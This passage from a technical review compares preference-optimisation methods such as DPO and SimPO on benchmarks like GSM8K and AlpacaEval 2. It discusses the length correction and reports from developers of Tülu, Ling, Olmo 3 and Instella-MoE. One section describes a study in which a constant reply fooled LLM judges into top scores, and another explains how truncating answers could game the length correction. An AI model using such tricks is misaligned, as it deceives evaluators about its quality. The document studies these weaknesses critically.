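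Of these methods, DPO and SimPO gained the most on chat and lost the most on GSM8K. ORPO lost only 4 points on GSM8K and CPO only 1, but each gained less than 3 points on AlpacaEval 2. Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, barely changed with any method.

Averaging all six older benchmarks almost hides the loss in mathematics. SimPO lowered the average only from 66.9% to 65.3%, because a 9-point rise on TruthfulQA offset half of the 18-point fall on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues suspect that TruthfulQA improved because the preference data contain examples that reward truthful answers.

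The size of the loss depended on the starting model, as these GSM8K scores show.

| Starting model | Before (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | KTO (%) | ORPO (%) | CPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

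SimPO lowered Llama-3-Base's GSM8K score by about twice as much as DPO did. It lowered Mistral-Instruct's score by 5 points, while DPO barely lowered it. Gemma-2-9B-it kept its score after both methods.

Meng and colleagues think models trained with ORPO kept their mathematical ability largely because of ORPO's supervised term, but the table only partly supports this. ORPO still lost almost 4 points on Mistral-Instruct, and KTO, which has no such term, gained 10 points on Mistral-Base. RRHF, a ranking method that includes a supervised term, dropped to 4.8% on Mistral-Base. A supervised term therefore seems to help in many settings, but it does not always preserve mathematical ability.

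### Possible reasons for the GSM8K losses

Meng and colleagues suggest several causes: the choice of training data, the training settings, mismatched chat templates, and a failure to make the preferred answers more likely. They did not separate these causes experimentally, but other results are relevant to two of them.

Training settings matter for Llama-3-Instruct. In the learning-rate experiment described earlier, the model lost 21 points on GSM8K at one learning rate. Halving that rate removed nearly all of the loss, and the length-controlled win rate still matched SimPO's score in the first table. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, though the gain on chat was smaller at the lower rate.

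A chat template is the fixed layout, with special markers for each speaker, in which a chat model receives its input. If developers test a model with a layout even slightly different from the one used in training, its score may fall even though it can still solve the problems. For example, SimPO's developers warn that a later version of the Llama 3 tokenizer sometimes inserts the marker for the start of the text twice, which can affect evaluation results.

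Two papers' results suggest that the test set-up had a large effect on how far SimPO's GSM8K score fell. Meng and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt, and the SimPO model scored 18 points below its starting model. Lu and colleagues used eight examples to test what appears to be the same released model. It solved 72.9% of the problems, only 2 points below its starting model.

However, a mismatch can't explain all of the losses. CPO lost very little in the same test where SimPO and DPO lost a lot, so preference training must at least have made some models more dependent on the layout than others. Also, the 21-point loss at the higher learning rate appeared in a test that used no solved examples and treated all models the same way.

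### Lu and colleagues' comparison

Lu and colleagues, who developed SamPO, ran a broader comparison on two models. They trained the models for most rows of the table themselves, using UltraFeedback. "SimPO, released" is the public model that Meng and colleagues trained. The table includes IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and PiQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

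| Starting model | Version | GSM8K | IFEval | PiQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B | Before | 40.6 | 37.2 | 81.4 | 55.5 | 33.8 | 10.0 |
| | DPO | 43.4 | 43.2 | 81.7 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| | SimPO | 29.6 | 47.2 | 81.4 | 56.1 | 38.3 | 7.8 |
| | SamPO | 41.6 | 45.3 | 80.9 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Before | 75.1 | 49.4 | 80.7 | 63.9 | 36.5 | 22.9 |
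| | DPO | 75.6 | 51.8 | 81.9 | 64.1 | 40.4 | 23.2 |
| | SimPO, retrained | 75.1 | 60.4 | 81.8 | 63.4 | 39.5 | 31.3 |
| | SimPO, released | 72.9 | 46.3 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| | SamPO | 76.6 | 57.0 | 81.7 | 64.0 | 41.1 | 32.0 |

On Tulu2-13B, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points and also made the model worse at chat. It improved the TruthfulQA score, though slightly less than DPO did. Its best result was on IFEval, where it beat every other version in the table.

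The released and retrained SimPO versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct differ more from each other than the retrained version does from the model trained with SamPO. The released version gained 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 and did best on TruthfulQA, but it fell below the starting model on the four other benchmarks. The retrained version gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Lu and colleagues call this a "seesaw" dilemma.

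The seesaw can't come from SimPO's loss alone, because both versions used that loss. The released model was trained on different preference pairs, which Meng and colleagues had generated with the starting model. Lu and colleagues kept nearly all settings the same across methods for each starting model. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it may have put SimPO at a disadvantage on Tulu2-13B, since SimPO's best settings vary between models.

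### How the length-controlled win rate is calculated

The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the baseline's, and it is easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own raw win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was prompted to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

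Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction $x$:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\tanh(L_x/s) + c\,d_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the judge's general preference for the evaluated model over the baseline. $L_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh levels off, lengthening an already long answer has little further effect. The term $d_x$ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues estimate $d_x$ once from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change old scores.

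The second step removes the length term and averages what remains:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100\cdot\operatorname{mean}_x\,\sigma\big(a + c\,d_x\big)$$

Suppose $a$ is −0.5, $b$ is 0.8, and the instruction is of average difficulty, so that $d_x$ is 0. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The regression then predicts a 53% chance that the judge prefers the model's answer. Without the length term, the chance is 38%.

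A developer could exploit the length correction by cutting off answers wherever the model does badly, because the regression would then attribute the bad results to length and remove them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues put a mild penalty on the length coefficient $b$, so that the regression attributes such failures to the model first.

The correction works fairly well. With it, the baseline's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when its instructions on length changed. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Even after the correction, an older version of GPT-4 scored 21.6% when told to be concise and 33.8% when told to be detailed, a larger gap than the one between DPO and SimPO in any of Meng and colleagues'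 settings.

The regression adjusts only for answer length, so the effects of lists, headings, a confident tone and other features that a judge may like stay in the score. It also can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

### What the correction does to SimPO's lead

SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that SimPO hardly exploits length, but their figures support a simpler explanation. Whichever method trained it, a model generally gains from the length correction if its answers are shorter than the baseline's, which average 2,049 characters.

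| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 1,477 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 1,868 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct, IPO | 2,024 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct, CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 |

On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's answers were longer than the baseline's, and correcting for length lowered its score. SimPO still led DPO by 5 to 10 points on both measures with the two Mistral models, so length doesn't explain its advantage there.

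In the later Llama-3-Instruct experiment, for which Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to label the preference pairs, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO led only after the length correction, by 53.7% to 48.2%, because its answers were 11% shorter. That lead is a real advantage only if users value brevity as much as the correction rewards it. On Arena-Hard, which has no such correction, SimPO was ahead by 1.3 points. Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good.

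### Constant answers that win

An LLM judge can also make much worse errors than favouring long answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives every question the same uninformative reply, which a human judge would never choose. The table compares its scores with the best verified scores on each leaderboard before October 2024, all with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

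| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction made matters worse. The constant text is short, so the correction added almost 10 points to its score.

This result shows that a high score from an automatic judge doesn't prove that a model's answers are useful. It is not direct evidence against SimPO or DPO models, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately designed the text to confuse the judge, and nobody has shown that ordinary preference training leads a model to write such text. Simpler attempts, such as texts that only praised themselves, won less than 1% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues also note that milder distortions can arise without any intent to cheat, when models learn from their training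 data a length or style that the judge scores highly.

### What people preferred

A test with real users is the best check on whether benchmark gains carry over to use. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who enter their own prompts and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meng and colleagues used only automatic scores during development, then submitted their best SimPO model, based on Gemma-2-9B-it, to Chatbot Arena. On 16 September 2024, it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The original Gemma model ranked 36th.

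The improvement can't be an artefact of an automatic judge, and it came without a loss on GSM8K or MMLU. However, the human votes do not confirm the size of the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, against 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo and 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus. Those scores would have suggested a rank well above the 25th place it took in the human vote.

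The vote also doesn't show that SimPO was better than DPO, because the ranking compared the SimPO model only with the original Gemma model. On automatic tests, the DPO version of the same model was close behind, scoring 67.8% to SimPO's 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.9% to SimPO's 59.1% on Arena-Hard.

The other human evaluation comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen1.5 on about 480,000 preference pairs. They employed 30 annotators to mark its answers as incorrect or acceptable on 500 to 1,000 difficult test cases in each of three areas.

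| Version | Reading comprehension (%) | Logical reasoning (%) | Role play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimisation | 81.3 | 69.5 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 85.3 | 73.3 | 57.4 |
| SamPO | 87.5 | 83.6 | 63.6 |

DPO improved comprehension and reasoning but slightly lowered role-play scores. The gain in reasoning, which most of Meng and colleagues' GSM8K tests did not show, is further evidence that DPO does not inherently reduce mathematical performance. SamPO's large lead in reasoning is harder to interpret, because its developers ran the evaluation and the marking scheme was coarse.

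### Tülu

Developers who release models for general use have to preserve performance in mathematics, code and knowledge while improving chat, so their technical reports provide a different kind of evidence from papers that introduce a method. Tülu, Ling, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE were all trained with DPO or a close variant, as was Llama 3, for which Meta added masking and an NLL term. None of the final models was trained with SimPO.

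*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reported that DPO training of the Tülu 2 models remained stable even at 70 billion parameters. Chat scores rose markedly, and most other abilities barely changed. The side effects were longer answers and a significant drop in scores on the multilingual test TydiQA, which a developer testing only in English would have missed.

*Tulu 3* (2024) compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which has the same form as LN-DPO, on an early version of the model trained with UltraFeedback. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. SimPO scored 51.8 with β = 2 and 52.9 with β = 10, both below the starting checkpoint. The developers tuned length-normalised DPO further and used it for the final models. Training took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model.

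This is a more useful test for a general-purpose model than AlpacaEval 2 alone, but it isn't enough to determine which loss is better, because two values of β are a small sample for a method that depends on its learning rate and margin. Length normalisation doesn't always improve DPO either. In tests by Meng and colleagues, it helped on Mistral-Base but lowered the score by 5 points on Mistral-Instruct.

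### Ling

*Every FLOP Counts* describes two phases of DPO for the Ling models. The first aimed to make answers helpful, accurate and harmless, using preference pairs scored by a language model and a reward model. The second aimed to make reasoning stable. Among problems with a definite answer, the developers chose those that the model solved between 20% and 60% of the time, so that its samples would include both good and bad solutions. They used the best sample as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one.

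The second phase included a negative log-likelihood term with a weight of 0.05 to guard against likelihood displacement. Meta used a weight of 0.2 for Llama 3.

The developers also tried DPO with a correction for length. It shortened the answers as intended, but plain DPO performed better overall, especially in mathematics and code. They attribute this to the correction weakening what the model learns from the long solutions that difficult problems often need. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear. The finding doesn't contradict *Tulu 3*, which divided by length and did not penalise it.

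The extra round of DPO on formatting alone raised the score on GaoKao, a test based on the Chinese university entrance examination, from 57.1% to 63.7%. This was a larger gain than that from the earlier DPO phases, which had raised the score from 51.7% to 57.1%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the format round added only half a point. Accuracy may therefore rise after preference training because the model gives correct answers it could already find in a format that the test's scoring rules accept.

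### Olmo 3 and later reports

*Olmo 3* (2025) treats DPO as a way to improve reasoning beyond what SFT can achieve. Further SFT on a stronger model's answers had stopped helping, so the developers paired those answers with much worse ones and trained on the pairs. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

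The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on a dataset from the Olmo 3 project. Each preference pair contains a reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. At first, DPO converged normally but produced a model that was less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT model. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

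Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Earlier in training, an extra loss term and regular adjustments to the router spread the tokens evenly over these experts. The developers had set both mechanisms for much higher learning rates than DPO uses. After they switched both off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning ability. Lower benchmark scores after preference training may therefore not be due to the preference loss, since the cause here seems to have been balancing mechanisms unrelated to preferences.

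*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a large quality gap between preferred and rejected answers is not enough by itself. It compares the original preference data for OLMo 2 1B with datasets in which one fixed model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The table gives changes in percentage points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

| Preference data | IFEval | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
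|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 2 mix | +9.2 | +3.6 | +3.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B against 1B | +5.8 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B against 1B | +4.3 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B against 9B | +1.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 32B against 0.6B | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B against 0.6B | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The best single pair of models achieved less than half the average gain of the original mix. The two Qwen3 models that supplied the reasoning traces for Instella-MoE produced almost no gain here. This doesn't refute the Olmo 3 recipe, since a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model may not benefit from the same data as a larger reasoning model. But it does show that DPO can improve a model noticeably or hardly at all, depending on the preference data.

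### SimPO as the default choice

Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers with moderate computing power and reasonable preference data. They recommend DPO for developers with varied, high-quality data and a well-suited reference model, and PPO when the data cover too few kinds of answers. They credit SimPO's success to its length normalisation, its target margin and the fact that it doesn't rely on a reference model, which might be unreliable.

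The benchmark table behind this advice should be read with caution. For Llama-3-8B, it gives GSM8K scores of 72.1% after SFT, 73.2% after DPO and 73.9% after SimPO, which suggests that preference training slightly improves mathematics. Meng and colleagues, whom the table credits for SimPO, report that GSM8K scores fell to 31.5% and 50.7% after SimPO on their two Llama-3 models, so the table omits the damage that SimPO can do to mathematical ability. The table also gives SimPO a length-controlled win rate of 31.5%, but Meng and colleagues report 22.0% and 44.7% for those models.

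Evidence cited in the survey suggests that improving the preference data can help more than changing the loss. In one study, better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3-Instruct, where relabelling the pairs with a stronger reward model raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO on the original pairs raised the win rate by 4.4 points.

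In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO, though they note that DPO could match its memory use by running the reference model separately from training. SimPO is a reasonable first method to try for a developer who mainly wants better chat answers, provided that the tests also cover mathematics and any other abilities that users depend on. For a general-purpose model, there is more support in the published recipes for DPO or its length-normalised variant.
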